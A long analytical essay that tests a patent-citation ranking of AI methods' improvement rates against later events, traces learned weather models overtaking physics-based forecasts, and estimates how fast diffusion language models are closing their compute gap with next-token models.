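AI patents are hard to find because patent offices file many of them under the product that uses the AI. Rezazadegan and colleagues kept a US patent if it belonged to an AI class in the international classification, if it belonged to a related class in a second system and contained an AI keyword, or if it contained three AI keywords. They searched only the abstract and the claims, which define what a patent protects, because many patents mentioned an AI method as background without using it. This left 19,978 patents. More than 87 percent of them also appear in a collection of AI patents that the US patent office compiled with a trained classifier.

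They then used the keywords to assign patents to categories, adapting a scheme from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks. The scheme separates technical methods from applications, and one patent can belong to several categories. For each category, they used Triulzi and colleagues' equation to convert average centrality to k.

| Method | How it works | k | Growth per year |
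|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based machine learning | Learns many local rules instead of one model for all the data | 0.92 | 2.5 times |
| Multi-task learning | Learns several tasks at once | 0.86 | 2.4 times |
| Cognitive modelling | Imitates the large-scale workings of a brain | 0.73 | 2.1 times |
| Logic programming | Encodes human logic for a computer to apply | 0.73 | 2.1 times |
| Meta-learning | Designs or tunes other learning methods | 0.69 | 2.0 times |
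| Semi-supervised learning | Learns from unlabelled as well as labelled data | 0.65 | 1.9 times |
| Neural networks and deep learning | Learns by adjusting the connections between layers of simple units | Below average | |

Rule-based machine learning was 2.6 standard deviations above the average method. Applications generally had higher rates:

| Application | k | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
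| Natural language generation | 1.96 | 7.1 times |
| Predictive analytics | 1.38 | 4.0 times |
| Dialogue | 1.20 | 3.3 times |
| Sentiment analysis | 1.15 | 3.2 times |
| Distributed AI | 0.92 | 2.5 times |
| Knowledge representation | 0.76 | 2.1 times |
| Speech processing | 0.72 | 2.1 times |
| Autonomous vehicles | 0.66 | 1.9 times |
| Robotics | 0.59 | 1.8 times |
| Computer vision | 0.47 | 1.6 times |
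| Signal separation | 0.27 | 1.3 times |
| Brain-computer interfaces | 0.10 | 1.1 times |

The rate for natural language generation is three times that of the fastest measured domain. It has no unit, so nobody can say what is supposed to have grown sevenfold each year. Rezazadegan and colleagues acknowledge that their results are "tricky" to validate without an agreed performance measure. They instead ask whether each rate is plausible, given what engineers know about the method.

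### Their reasons for deep learning's low rate

Rezazadegan and colleagues called the below-average rate for deep learning perhaps their most striking result. Their main explanation is that improving deep-learning models takes so much computation. They cite an estimate by Neil Thompson and others that, in practice, improving a model's performance by a factor of m takes m⁹ times as much computation, so doubling performance would take 512 times as much.

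How slow that is depends on how fast computation grows. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, estimate that computing resources double roughly every two years. At that pace a 512-fold increase takes 18 years, and k is about 0.04, close to the rate for milling machines. If developers also spend more, so that the computation they use doubles every six months, the same increase takes four and a half years. In terms of k = r·g, deep learning would have low returns to computation and a fast-growing supply of it. Rezazadegan and colleagues doubted that the supply could keep growing so fast.

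They also mention the energy large models consume and how hard it is to understand how a model reaches its conclusions. Citing other researchers, they say deep learning has an advantage only on raw numerical data such as images.

Rezazadegan and colleagues calculated the rate from patent citations alone and found these reasons afterward. Some of the reasons conflict with other parts of the paper. For example, they say that a technology's rate of improvement is intrinsic and that more spending cannot speed up a slow technology. But if deep learning advanced because developers used more and more computation, spending did affect its rate.

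They also attribute rule-based learning's high rate of improvement to its use of genetic algorithms, fuzzy logic and Bayesian networks, on the principle that technologies improve faster when they can draw on progress elsewhere. But this principle could have explained the opposite ranking just as well. Their own analysis of citations between AI methods shows that neural-network patents draw on many other methods, including logic programming and reinforcement learning, while meta-learning patents draw noticeably on only one, even though meta-learning has one of the higher rates.

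### The applications since 2020

Natural language generation, the writing of text by computers, looks like an excellent choice for first place. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after Rezazadegan and colleagues submitted their paper and two years after the last patents in their data. According to WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), large language models are now the most patented kind of generative AI, with 14,100 patent families published in 2025, each covering one invention. WIPO also reports that models introduced since late 2024, which work through a problem step by step before answering, have made substantial gains on science, mathematics and coding tests.

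Gains on tests are better evidence of improvement than patents are. Rezazadegan and colleagues treat the "flurry of activity" in generative AI as validation, but elsewhere they argue that activity does not show progress. They point out that wind power has 2,493 patents and magnetic resonance imaging only 1,769, although imaging improved about five times as fast. A boom in language-model patents doesn't measure performance either. The tests do show rapid improvement, but they don't show that performance grew sevenfold a year.

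Ranking one application first correctly is also limited evidence for the method. The table has 12 applications, so a random choice would have put natural language generation first one time in 12. It was also not an obscure choice by 2020, because OpenAI had already released GPT-3. Rezazadegan and colleagues cite the cost of training this large language model as a sign of deep learning's limits.

Computer vision's low ranking is harder to judge. Its k of 0.47 is low only compared with other AI applications, and just three of the 30 measured domains improved faster. Work on images has also remained very active. WIPO's *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025* counts more than 13,800 patent families on generating images and video that year, more than for any other type of content. Rezazadegan and colleagues discuss text generation and speech generation as separate applications, but not image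 generation, so it is unclear whether progress in image generation is evidence against their figure for vision.

Developers have since made the boundary less meaningful. WIPO describes 2024 as the year when leading models began to handle text, images, audio, video and code within one system. Improving such a system can make it better at both writing and vision. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) had already described a shift in AI from methods for specific applications to more general learning systems. This shift makes any ranking by application harder to test over time.

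### The methods since 2020

No method near the top of the other table has displaced deep learning. According to WIPO, the most important kinds of generative model are large language models, generative adversarial networks, diffusion models, variational autoencoders and autoregressive models, all of which normally use neural networks. Rezazadegan and colleagues wrote that their results show which parts of AI are "more worthy of investment". An investor who saw the ranking in 2020 and moved money from deep learning to rule-based learning would have missed the largest expansion in the field's history.

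The dominance of deep learning doesn't strictly refute the ranking, because a method can improve quickly and remain far behind. The paper's discussion gives deep learning's k only relative to the average, so suppose it was 0.50. Rule-based learning, at 0.92, would have gained on deep learning by a factor of 12 in six years, but if it had started 100 times behind, it would still be 8 times behind.

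But at k = 0.92, rule-based learning would also have become 250 times better by 2026. An improvement that large should have been visible at least in tasks that suit the method, such as those where people need to understand how a program reached its decision. The ranking looks wrong, but nobody has measured by how much. A direct test would need a performance record for rule-based learning, which Rezazadegan and colleagues don't provide.

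Their more specific warning, that deep learning could hit a bottleneck because of the computation it needs, has also not come true so far. Developers have continued to improve deep learning, partly by using more computation when a model answers a question as well as when they train it. WIPO adds that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed in early 2025 that a model could reach competitive results in reasoning for a fraction of the previously assumed training cost. A rule like m⁹ therefore describes the methods of one period and can become outdated when the methods improve.

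A more basic problem with the comparison is that many of the categories are not competitors. Multi-task learning is a way to train a model, and the model can be a neural network, so asking whether it will improve faster than deep learning partly means comparing a training method with the models it trains. Rezazadegan and colleagues found that neural-network patents overlapped most with multi-task learning, transfer learning (reusing what a model learned on one task for another), neuromorphic computing (hardware and software that imitate neurons) and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error).

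The high rates for multi-task and semi-supervised learning might count as an early sign of the success of large language models, which perform many tasks and learn mostly from unlabelled text. This reading has some merit, but it makes the ranking very hard to prove wrong, because some highly ranked method will probably contribute to whatever succeeds. It also doesn't justify the top rank of rule-based learning, whose patents overlap little with those on neural networks.

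The split between methods and applications causes another problem. Text generation has the highest rate in the study and neural networks a below-average one, which makes little sense because today's best text generators are neural networks. Rezazadegan and colleagues say that their low figure covers deep learning as a theoretical method, and that its uses in language and vision belong under those applications. A patent on a dialogue system that did not mention neural networks in its abstract or claims could therefore count towards dialogue and not deep learning. In their data, patent sets for methods and applications overlapped much less than sets within either group, so the deep-learning category probably leaves out many of the inventions that used deep learning most successfully.

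### Possible causes of the error

A patent-based ranking can miss advances in AI because, as Rezazadegan and colleagues acknowledge, researchers often publish their work freely. Nobody patented backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, and companies release tools such as Meta's PyTorch library as open-source software. The gap between publications and patents remained large after their data ended. Mondaq's *WIPO issues a patent landscape report on generative artificial intelligence (GenAI)* reports more than 34,000 scientific publications on generative AI in 2023, up from 116 in 2014, while WIPO counts about 14,000 patent families for 2023. Companies also keep some advances secret. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* finds that OpenAI patents product features such as image generation and text editing more than the basic designs of its models, and seems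 to rely mainly on trade secrets and speed.

Patents also lag behind research. According to WIPO, patent applications are usually published 18 months after filing, and patent offices take longer still to grant a patent. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, so few patents that built on it could have been granted by September 2020.

These gaps can distort a rate, but they don't explain the ranking well. Text generation has the same problems of secrecy, open publication and delay, yet it ranked first. Missing patents also lower an average only if they would have scored higher than those that remain, which is impossible to check from the patents alone.

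A category with few patents can have a high average centrality by chance. Suppose centrality varies between patents with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average over 25 patents then has a standard error of 0.04, which produces an error of about 28 percent in k under the exponential equation. With 2,500 patents, the error in k is about 2.5 percent. If 20 categories of 25 patents all had the same true rate, the highest estimate would typically be about 60 percent too high.

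The sizes in this example are invented, but rule-based learning does have far fewer patents than deep learning. Triulzi and colleagues left out domains with fewer than 100 patents when they tested the method. Chance may therefore have helped put rule-based learning first, but it cannot explain deep learning's low position, because an average over many patents varies much less.

Deep learning may have scored low partly because so many people use it. Rezazadegan and colleagues found that it had many more patents than rule-based learning but a smaller share with high centrality. Suppose deep learning had 3,000 patents, of which 20 percent were highly central, and rule-based learning had 50, of which 50 percent were. Deep learning would have 600 highly central patents to rule-based learning's 25, but a lower average centrality. When a method becomes popular, companies patent many routine uses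 of it, and those patents can pull down the average even while the number of important inventions grows.

The average also gives a neural network patent from 1995 the same weight as one from 2020, because the category covers all periods. Rezazadegan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the regression. They also acknowledge that most AI patents combine AI with another technology, which may be the source of a patent's centrality.

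In Triulzi and Magee's data, which include no software, the equation overestimates k threefold at the top of its range, where it gives a value of about 1. The four fastest AI applications all have estimates above 1, where nobody has checked the equation. Natural language generation would need a centrality of about 0.9 to get its estimate.

Even within that range, centrality is little help in ranking domains that score above 0.6. A rate of 0.47 implies a centrality of roughly 0.65, so 16 of the 18 rates in the two tables fall in this region. This limitation is probably the best explanation for the error, because it applies to the whole ranking and would remain even if the patent records were complete and the categories didn't overlap. The success with natural language generation may therefore have been luck.

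Even if the equation's errors were no worse for AI than for the 30 domains, the ranking would be a poor guide to which methods improve faster. Rule-based learning would have about a 53 percent chance of improving faster than multi-task learning, and a 76 percent chance of improving faster than a method estimated at 0.50. Natural language generation would have about a 95 percent chance of improving faster than computer vision. The large differences between applications therefore deserve more confidence than the small ones between methods, but all three percentages are too high because the relationship is weak at high centrality.

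### Other uses of patents and papers

Nobody seems to have published a reply to this ranking or an attempt to replicate it. A replication would now be easier, because the US patent office has extended its own collection. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) covers US patents and published applications through 2023 and uses an improved method for identifying AI. Including applications would shorten the delay, and three more years of patents would cover much of the early work on transformers.

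The choice of patents could change the results. *Measuring artificial intelligence* compares the growth of AI patenting from 1990 onwards under four definitions of an AI patent, because researchers do not agree on one. A ranking of methods would be more convincing if it stayed roughly the same under several definitions, and if rankings made with patents up to 2010 or 2015 agreed with the later one. If rule-based learning fell from first place to the middle when a few dozen patents changed, its first place would mean little.

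Rezazadegan and colleagues used patents rather than scientific papers because scientists cite their own work and sometimes cite papers they did not use, whereas patent applicants have a legal duty to cite earlier inventions. Papers would capture more of the field, however, and the researchers suggest applying centrality to the citations between AI preprints.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, compared five subfields on 12 indicators of influence, collaboration and authorship, using 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. Computer vision had the strongest academic influence, while language processing developed relatively steadily. Patent centrality, by contrast, had put the language applications far above vision. The results are compatible because academic influence and improvement rate are different measures,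 but someone who used influence as a substitute for k would have favored vision over language.

Douglas and Verstyuk also use patents, publications and results on machine-learning tests, but they study AI as a whole. They find that patents and publications double about every ten years, five times more slowly than computing resources, and argue that the number of researchers accounts for much of the difference. Their work helps explain the field's overall pace but doesn't provide a way to choose between deep learning and a rival method.

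## Weather forecasts from learned models and from physics

Rezazadegan and colleagues had to rank AI methods without a common measure of performance. Weather forecasters have standard measures, so we can track newer neural networks, which learn from records of past weather, against the established computer models, which calculate future weather from the laws of physics. The neural networks started far behind and moved slightly ahead.

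### Two ways to make a forecast

A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere. Observations don't cover every place and height, so forecasting centres combine them with the previous forecast to fill the gaps, a step called data assimilation. A supercomputer then divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for fluid flow and heat in every cell, one short time step after another, until it reaches the time being forecast. Clouds and other processes too small for the grid are represented by approximate formulas.

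The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is the best global model by the usual measures. A ten-day IFS forecast took about an hour on 11,664 processor cores, according to Rasp, Dueben and colleagues in *WeatherBench* (2020).

A learned forecast needs the same kind of starting estimate, but a neural network replaces the equations. *Improving data-driven global weather prediction using deep convolutional neural networks* (Weyn, Durran and Caruana, 2020) describes a network that takes in the state of the atmosphere and outputs its state some hours later. Training adjusts the network until its outputs resemble what happened next in the historical record. To forecast several days ahead, the network repeatedly takes its own output as its next input. Other networks forecast the third or fifth day directly. Once trained, a network takes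 very little computation to run. The one in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (Keisler, 2022) produced a five-day forecast in 0.8 seconds on a single graphics processor (GPU).

### The error series

Forecasters often judge a model by how well it predicts the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. That height is around 5.5 kilometres, and it rises and falls as large weather systems pass. The score is the root mean squared error:

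error = √(average of w·(f − o)²)

Here f is the forecast height at a grid point, o is the actual height, and w weights each point by the area it represents.

The series starts in February 2020, when Rasp, Dueben and colleagues released WeatherBench, a shared dataset with fixed test years (2017 and 2018) and a fixed score. Earlier studies had used different data and grids. WeatherBench included a simple neural network as a baseline. Weyn and colleagues followed in March. In August, *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations* (Rasp and Thuerey, 2020) improved on both with two networks, one better at three-day forecasts and the other at five-day ones. Keisler's figures come from *Scaling Spherical CNNs* (2023).

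The last row of the table is an estimate for Pangu-Weather, a model from the Chinese company Huawei. *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) reported that it beat the best physics model on every variable tested. The review *AI for atmosphere–ocean sciences* puts Pangu-Weather's errors 10 percent below those of the IFS on key variables, so the estimates in that row are the IFS figures reduced by 10 percent.

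| Date | Forecast | Grid spacing | Error at 3 days (metres) | Error at 5 days (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | IFS, operational | 0.1° | 15.7 | 34.0 |
| 2017–2018 | IFS, coarse version | 1.9° | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| February 2020 | WeatherBench's simple network | 5.6° | 63.8 | 77.2 |
| March 2020 | Weyn and colleagues | 1.9° | 38.0 | 62.3 |
| August 2020 | Rasp and Thuerey | 5.6° | 27.3 | 50.9 |
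| February 2022 | Keisler | 1° | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| Late 2022 | Pangu-Weather | 0.25° | about 14 | about 31 |

The papers report errors in geopotential, which converts to metres when divided by 9.81. All the rows except the last two use the same WeatherBench test. Keisler used other test years and a finer grid, with some smoothing. The finer grid probably matters little, because the WeatherBench scores that were recomputed at higher resolution changed by less than 1 percent.

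A second learned model outperformed the IFS at about the same time as Pangu-Weather. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *GraphCast* that December. According to *AI for atmosphere–ocean sciences*, it beat the IFS on 90 percent of the targets in its evaluation.

### What the early rate implied

Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) estimate in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* that physics-based forecasts have gained, over the long run, about one day of useful range per decade, so a five-day forecast is about as good as a four-day forecast was ten years earlier.

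To compare this with learned models, we can convert it to k, defining performance as one divided by the error. The IFS's error grows from 15.7 metres on day three to 34.0 on day five, about 47 percent a day. Gaining one day in ten years therefore means dividing the error by 1.47 over that period, which gives k = 0.04, close to the rates for milling machines and incandescent bulbs.

The challenger's entries up to 2021 cover only the six months from February to August 2020. Over that period, its error fell at a rate of 1.70 a year for three-day forecasts and 0.83 a year for five-day forecasts. In August its error was still 74 percent higher than the IFS's at three days and 49 percent higher at five. The overtaking formula predicts that the challenger would catch up four to six months later.

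Much of that rate comes from the weakness of the first entry, which its makers offered only as a starting point. If we measure from Weyn and colleagues' model instead, the rates are about 0.79 and 0.49, and the predicted crossing moves to between May and July 2021. The actual crossing came in late 2022. Extrapolating from the early rate correctly predicted that learned models would overtake soon, but the dates were between one and two years too early. Three results in half a year are too few for a useful error band.

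Learned models improved much more slowly after August 2020. Keisler wrote in February 2022 that, as far as he knew, the two best learned systems were still the ones from 2020. Between August 2020 and late 2022, the rate of improvement was about 0.28 for three-day forecasts and 0.22 for five-day forecasts, still at least five times the rate for physics-based forecasts.

In 2020, comparing the networks with coarser versions of ECMWF's model was probably more informative than looking at their rate of improvement. Rasp and Thuerey's network matched the 1.9° version at three days, though it was slightly worse at five. Weyn and colleagues' network beat an even coarser 2.8° version, though it tracked only 8 layers of data and ECMWF's model tracked at least 187. These comparisons favored the networks, because ECMWF had not tuned its model for coarse grids. They still suggested that much of the networks'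 deficit came from their low resolution, which more computing power could fix.

### Why researchers expected a ceiling

Specialists at the time expected less progress than the rate of improvement suggested. Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues (2021), in *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, thought it "not inconceivable" that physics models would one day become obsolete, but only after several fundamental breakthroughs. Rasp and Thuerey, who had just set the record, wrote that the remaining gap was "unlikely to be closed with a purely data-driven approach".

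Rasp and Thuerey's reason was a shortage of data. Forty years of hourly records contain about 350,000 snapshots of the atmosphere, but consecutive snapshots are nearly identical. If a new weather situation arises once a day, there are only about 15,000 separate examples. When they enlarged their network, its forecasts improved by less each time, and the gap between its scores on training data and on new data widened. They concluded that the amount of data probably limits how much skill a model can reach. Data would be even scarcer at the resolution of the IFS, because they had used climate simulations as extra training data, and most such simulations were too coarse.

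The ceiling turned out to be specific to their design. Keisler used essentially the same historical record, without the climate simulations, and found no sign that his network was memorising its training data. His network moved forward six hours at a time and tracked 78 quantities at each of 65,160 points. He argued that weather over short times and distances follows simpler rules that are easier to learn. A network that learns local rules can also get thousands of examples from each snapshot, so 15,000 weather situations provide much more training data.

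In early 2020, forecasting in short steps had looked like the worst option. WeatherBench's simple network had an error of 114 metres at three days using this method, compared with 95 metres for a forecast of no change in the weather. Small errors in each step carried into the next and grew. Rasp and Thuerey saw the same problem with their own design and concluded that predicting the target day directly would probably work better.

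Weyn and colleagues reduced the problem by training their network on the results of two successive passes, so it learned to work from its own imperfect output. Keisler extended this to 12 steps, or three days. Of the two kinds of network, the one that later overtook the IFS had the worse scores in February 2020, so anyone choosing by those scores would have abandoned it.

Schultz and colleagues had also asked whether deep learning could replace data assimilation as well as the forecast model. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast do not replace data assimilation, so their success doesn't refute the whole 2021 assessment. But the assessment was too pessimistic about the forecast model. A year after it appeared, one author brought learned forecasts close to the IFS, spending about $370 on the final training run.

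### The position in 2026

Learned models have moved from research into regular use. ECMWF began running one of its own, the AIFS, alongside the IFS in February 2025. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) reports that forecasting centres have rapidly adopted and extended these methods. According to *ArchesWeatherGen*, learned models now outperform the IFS on a wide range of scores and use orders of magnitude less computation per forecast.

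When learned models overtook the IFS in accuracy, their lead was modest. An error 10 percent below the IFS's is equivalent to about six and a half hours of extra forecast, or less than three years of progress at the IFS's usual rate. Learned models had a far larger advantage in speed, even when their forecasts were poor. They might never have trailed the IFS in accuracy per unit of computation.

Part of the lead in accuracy may also come from a score that favours hedged forecasts when the weather is uncertain. Suppose a storm has an even chance of lowering the pressure surface by 100 metres or leaving it unchanged. A forecaster who always predicts the full drop is right half the time and 100 metres wrong the other half, for a root-mean-square error of 71 metres. One who always predicts a drop of 50 metres is never right but has an error of only 50 metres. Networks trained to minimise squared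 error learn to make this second kind of forecast, and their weather maps become smoother as the forecasts extend further ahead.

A fairer test compares the learned models with a physics forecast that is similarly smooth. ECMWF also runs 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and averaging them blurs the details. In *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), the leading learned models had lower errors than this average only up to three to six days ahead, depending on the model and the variable. Their lead at three days therefore seems to reflect better forecasting, but some of their lead at five days may come from smoothing.

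Physics models keep an advantage in fine detail. The IFS has a grid of about 9 kilometres, while Pangu-Weather and GraphCast use grids of roughly 30 kilometres. Standard scores don't show this difference because evaluators first average all forecasts onto a much coarser grid. Rasp and colleagues warn that when two forecasts score equally on that grid, the finer one may still be better, since it can resolve small features that matter to people.

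The evidence on extreme weather is more mixed. The early networks handled it badly. Rasp and Thuerey's five-day rainfall forecasts contained no extreme events, and Weyn and colleagues' model underestimated the stationary high-pressure systems that cause droughts and heat waves. GraphCast was a clear improvement, and *AI for atmosphere–ocean sciences* credits it with better predictions of tropical cyclone tracks and of atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air. But smoothing does more damage to forecasts of a storm's strongest winds or heaviest rain than to forecasts of its track.

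Developers can avoid the smoothing by training a network to produce many sharp forecasts instead of one average. ArchesWeatherGen does this, and it takes so little computation to run that large sets of forecasts are practical. Rainfall forecasts will still be hard to judge, because most of these models learn from a historical record that sometimes differs greatly from rain gauge readings.

### A challenger that depends on the incumbent

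That record is ERA5, a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather that fills the gaps between observations with the output of a physics model. ECMWF produced it by running a 2016 version of the IFS over past decades and correcting it with observations every 12 hours. All the learned models in the table trained on ERA5, so they learned partly from the IFS, the established physics model.

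This dependence shows in the learned models' errors, which zigzag every six hours. For a forecast that starts at midnight, the first six hours fall within a single correction period, so a network only has to imitate the IFS, as Rasp and colleagues point out. During the next six hours, ERA5 moves into a new period with new observations, and the network also has to predict the effect of the correction, which is harder.

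Those corrections also help explain how a network can outperform the model that produced its training data. When the IFS repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, the observations bring ERA5 closer to the real weather, and the network trains on the corrected version. Lam and colleagues note that researchers cannot use historical weather data directly to improve traditional physics models.

Rasp and Thuerey relied even more on physics-based models, training their networks first on 150 years of simulated weather from a climate model and then on ERA5. Adding the simulated data lowered the three-day error from 32.0 metres to 27.3, which accounts for nearly half of their improvement over Weyn and colleagues. A network trained only on simulated weather had an error of 32.9 metres, almost as low as that of one trained only on ERA5.

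Learned models also depend on the physics-based model each time they make a forecast, because data assimilation supplies their starting conditions. In research tests these conditions usually come from ERA5, which gives the learned models an unfair advantage. ERA5's estimate for midnight uses observations from up to nine hours later, while a centre forecasting in real time can wait only three hours. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast's errors differed by up to 5 percent depending on whether its starting conditions included the later observations. If Pangu-Weather benefits as much, half of its 10 percent lead could come from this advantage.

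Keisler adjusted for the problem by counting each of his forecasts as six hours shorter than it was. At the rate his errors grew, this is equivalent to raising the errors by about 9 percent, to 19.5 metres at three days and 38 metres at five. After the adjustment, his model was generally better than the main American physics model, the GFS, but generally worse than the IFS. Learned models passed the GFS several months before they passed the IFS.

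If every centre stopped running physics-based data assimilation, these learned models would have no starting point for the next day's forecast. Keisler suggested training a network to go directly from observations to forecasts, which would remove the need for data assimilation. Until such a system matches the others, overtaking means replacing the physics-based forecast model while still relying on physics-based data assimilation. The model in *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* combines a physics solver with learned components, so it belongs to neither side of the comparison.

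The overtaking formula assumes that the incumbent's progress widens the gap, but here some of that progress also improves the challenger. Forecasts are currently useful out to about 10 days, and the atmosphere's limit is thought to be around 15. According to studies that Rasp and colleagues cite, better models could add about half of the remaining five days and better starting conditions the other half. Better starting conditions would improve both kinds of forecast, so they would not help the IFS regain its lead. The shared limit also means that the challenger's rate of improvement cannot be extrapolated far.

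### How much of the rate came from scale

The challenger's rate also depended on a very large increase in resources:

| Model | Numbers predicted per step | Training, in chip-days | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasp and Thuerey, August 2020 | 6,000 | about 1 | 2 |
| Keisler, February 2022 | 5 million | 5.5 | 1 |
| Pangu-Weather, late 2022 | 72 million | 3,072 | 6 |
| GraphCast, December 2022 | 236 million | about 900 | 18 |

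The second column is the number of grid points times the number of quantities at each point. GraphCast, for example, has 227 layers of data, according to *Advancing Parsimonious Deep Learning Weather Prediction using the HEALPix Mesh* (2023), and a grid of about a million points. Chip-days are a rough measure because the four teams used different chips. Author counts are rougher still, but they reflect the arrival of large companies in a field where small academic teams set the early records.

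From Rasp and Thuerey's network to Pangu-Weather, the computation used for training grew by a factor of about 3,000 in a little over two years, while the three-day forecast error roughly halved. If computation is used as a measure of research input, the returns, r, are below 0.1. The rate of improvement, k = r·g, therefore came mostly from a very high g, with computation growing about thirtyfold a year, which no field can keep up for long.

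However, the returns fell over those two years. About two-thirds of the improvement had come by Keisler's model, which needed only 5.5 chip-days, although his GPU was more powerful and had nearly four times the memory. The returns were therefore about 0.2 between August 2020 and February 2022, and below 0.04 from Keisler to Pangu-Weather. A better design produced most of the gain with little compute, while the last part, which took learned models past the IFS, required an extremely large amount.

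This calculation somewhat understates the gains from the larger models. Much of their extra computation went into finer grids and more variables, which barely affect the error in one smooth pressure surface. Users who need local wind or temperature forecasts benefited more than the score indicates.

The computation needed for training also fell. The model FuXi, which Rasp and colleagues include in their 2023 comparison, has the same grid spacing as Pangu-Weather and trained for about eight days on eight GPUs, or 64 chip-days. That is about a fiftieth of Pangu-Weather's total, though on newer chips. FuXi's forecasts up to 15 days ahead had errors similar to those of ECMWF's 50-forecast average. An analyst who had estimated the returns from Pangu-Weather's training run would have greatly overestimated how much computation the next good model needed.

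## Diffusion language models and next-token models

The learned weather models that overtook the physics models needed thousands of times more training computation than the learned models of 2020. Researchers who compare language models estimate directly how much more computation a new design needs to match the established one. In this section, the established design is the next-token model, which nearly all large language models use, and the new one is the diffusion language model, which adapts a method first developed for generating images.

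### How each model produces text

Both kinds of model work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A next-token model, also called an autoregressive model, reads the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It runs once for every token it writes and cannot start on a token before it has chosen the previous one.

Masked diffusion is the most common kind of diffusion language model. In training, a program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model learns to predict them from the visible tokens on both sides. To write, the model starts with a passage in which every token is hidden. At each step it predicts the hidden tokens and keeps some of its predictions, until the passage is complete. The developer chooses the number of steps, so a passage of 1,000 tokens might take 1,000 steps or 100. Using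 fewer steps is faster but makes mismatched tokens more likely, because the model chooses each token independently of the others in the same step. For example, if "San Francisco" and "Los Angeles" both fit, it may write "San Angeles".

Another kind of diffusion, continuous diffusion, turns each token into a list of numbers, adds random noise and trains the model to remove it. Uniform diffusion replaces tokens with random ones, so the model has to identify which are wrong. The model can also revise tokens it chose earlier.

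Diffusion models have a harder task to learn. As von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues explain in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), a masked model learns to fill in text in every possible order, not just left to right.

### The compute multiple

Researchers score a language model by its loss, which is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that appear in text it has not seen. They can calculate the loss exactly for a next-token model, but for a diffusion model they have usually calculated only an upper bound, so the true loss may be lower.

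The compute multiple compares the training computation that each approach needs to reach the same loss:

compute multiple = computation the challenger needs / computation the incumbent needs

To compare diffusion and next-token models, researchers fix several compute budgets, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). At each budget, they train models of different sizes, giving the smaller ones more text, and record the lowest loss. They then fit a curve to these lowest losses for each approach and compare how much compute the two approaches need to reach the same loss.

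*Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* (Gulrajani and Hashimoto, 2023) made the first such estimate. Its continuous diffusion model, Plaid, needed about 64 times as much computation as a next-token model. *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, October 2024) estimated that masked diffusion needed about 16 times as much.

### A yearly rate from two studies

The multiple fell by a factor of four in the 17 months between the two papers. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing it by 1.42 years gives a rate of 0.98 a year. At that rate, the multiple shrinks each year to about three-eighths of its previous size. By the overtaking formula, diffusion would close the remaining sixteenfold gap in 2.8 years, in August 2027. The multiple should have been about 4.3 in February 2026 and 2.3 in October 2026.

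Three papers from 2026 provide a check. In February, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues compared masked diffusion, uniform diffusion and a hybrid called Eso-LM (*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*). In May, Yang, Guo and colleagues returned to Plaid's method (*Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language*). In October, Wang, He and colleagues trained about 1,700 models to test several newer designs (*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*).

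| Date | Challenger | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Continuous diffusion (Plaid) | 64 |
| October 2024 | Masked diffusion | 16 |
| February 2026 | Masked diffusion, original training objective | 16 |
| February 2026 | Masked diffusion, less noisy objective | 14 |
| February 2026 | Uniform diffusion | 23 |
| February 2026 | Eso-LM | 32 |
| May 2026 | Continuous diffusion, modernised Plaid | 20 |
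| October 2026 | Masked diffusion, scored with the bound | 17.8 |
| October 2026 | Masked diffusion, scored exactly | 12.8 |
| October 2026 | Diffusion in blocks of 32 tokens | 7.8 |
| October 2026 | Diffusion in blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6 |
| October 2026 | Diffusion in blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 |

According to the introduction to the February paper, the less noisy objective brings masked diffusion "within about 12%" of next-token models. But the results section shows a much smaller improvement, with the multiple falling from 16 to 14, a saving of about 12 percent.

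Researchers who scored masked diffusion with the bound, as Nie and colleagues had, found almost no progress in two years. The forecast of 2.3 looks more accurate when compared with the last row of the table, but that row is for a different kind of model.

The forecast failed mainly because its two starting figures came from different experiments. Gulrajani and Hashimoto used continuous diffusion, passages of 256 tokens and budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP. Nie and colleagues used masked diffusion, a different text dataset, passages of 2,048 tokens and budgets from 6×10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. Yang and colleagues trained new models with Plaid's method, using an updated network design and conditions close to Nie's, and found a multiple of 20 instead of 64. The multiple for masked diffusion is 14 to 16 in nearly the same set-up. Switching from continuous to masked diffusion therefore reduces the multiple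 by a factor of about 1.25 to 1.4, far less than the factor of four between the two original papers' figures.

Some of the fall from 64 to 20 is real progress, because the updated design also improved Plaid's results on a fixed dataset. But that progress came in 2026, and a chart of the first two papers would have shown it happening before October 2024.

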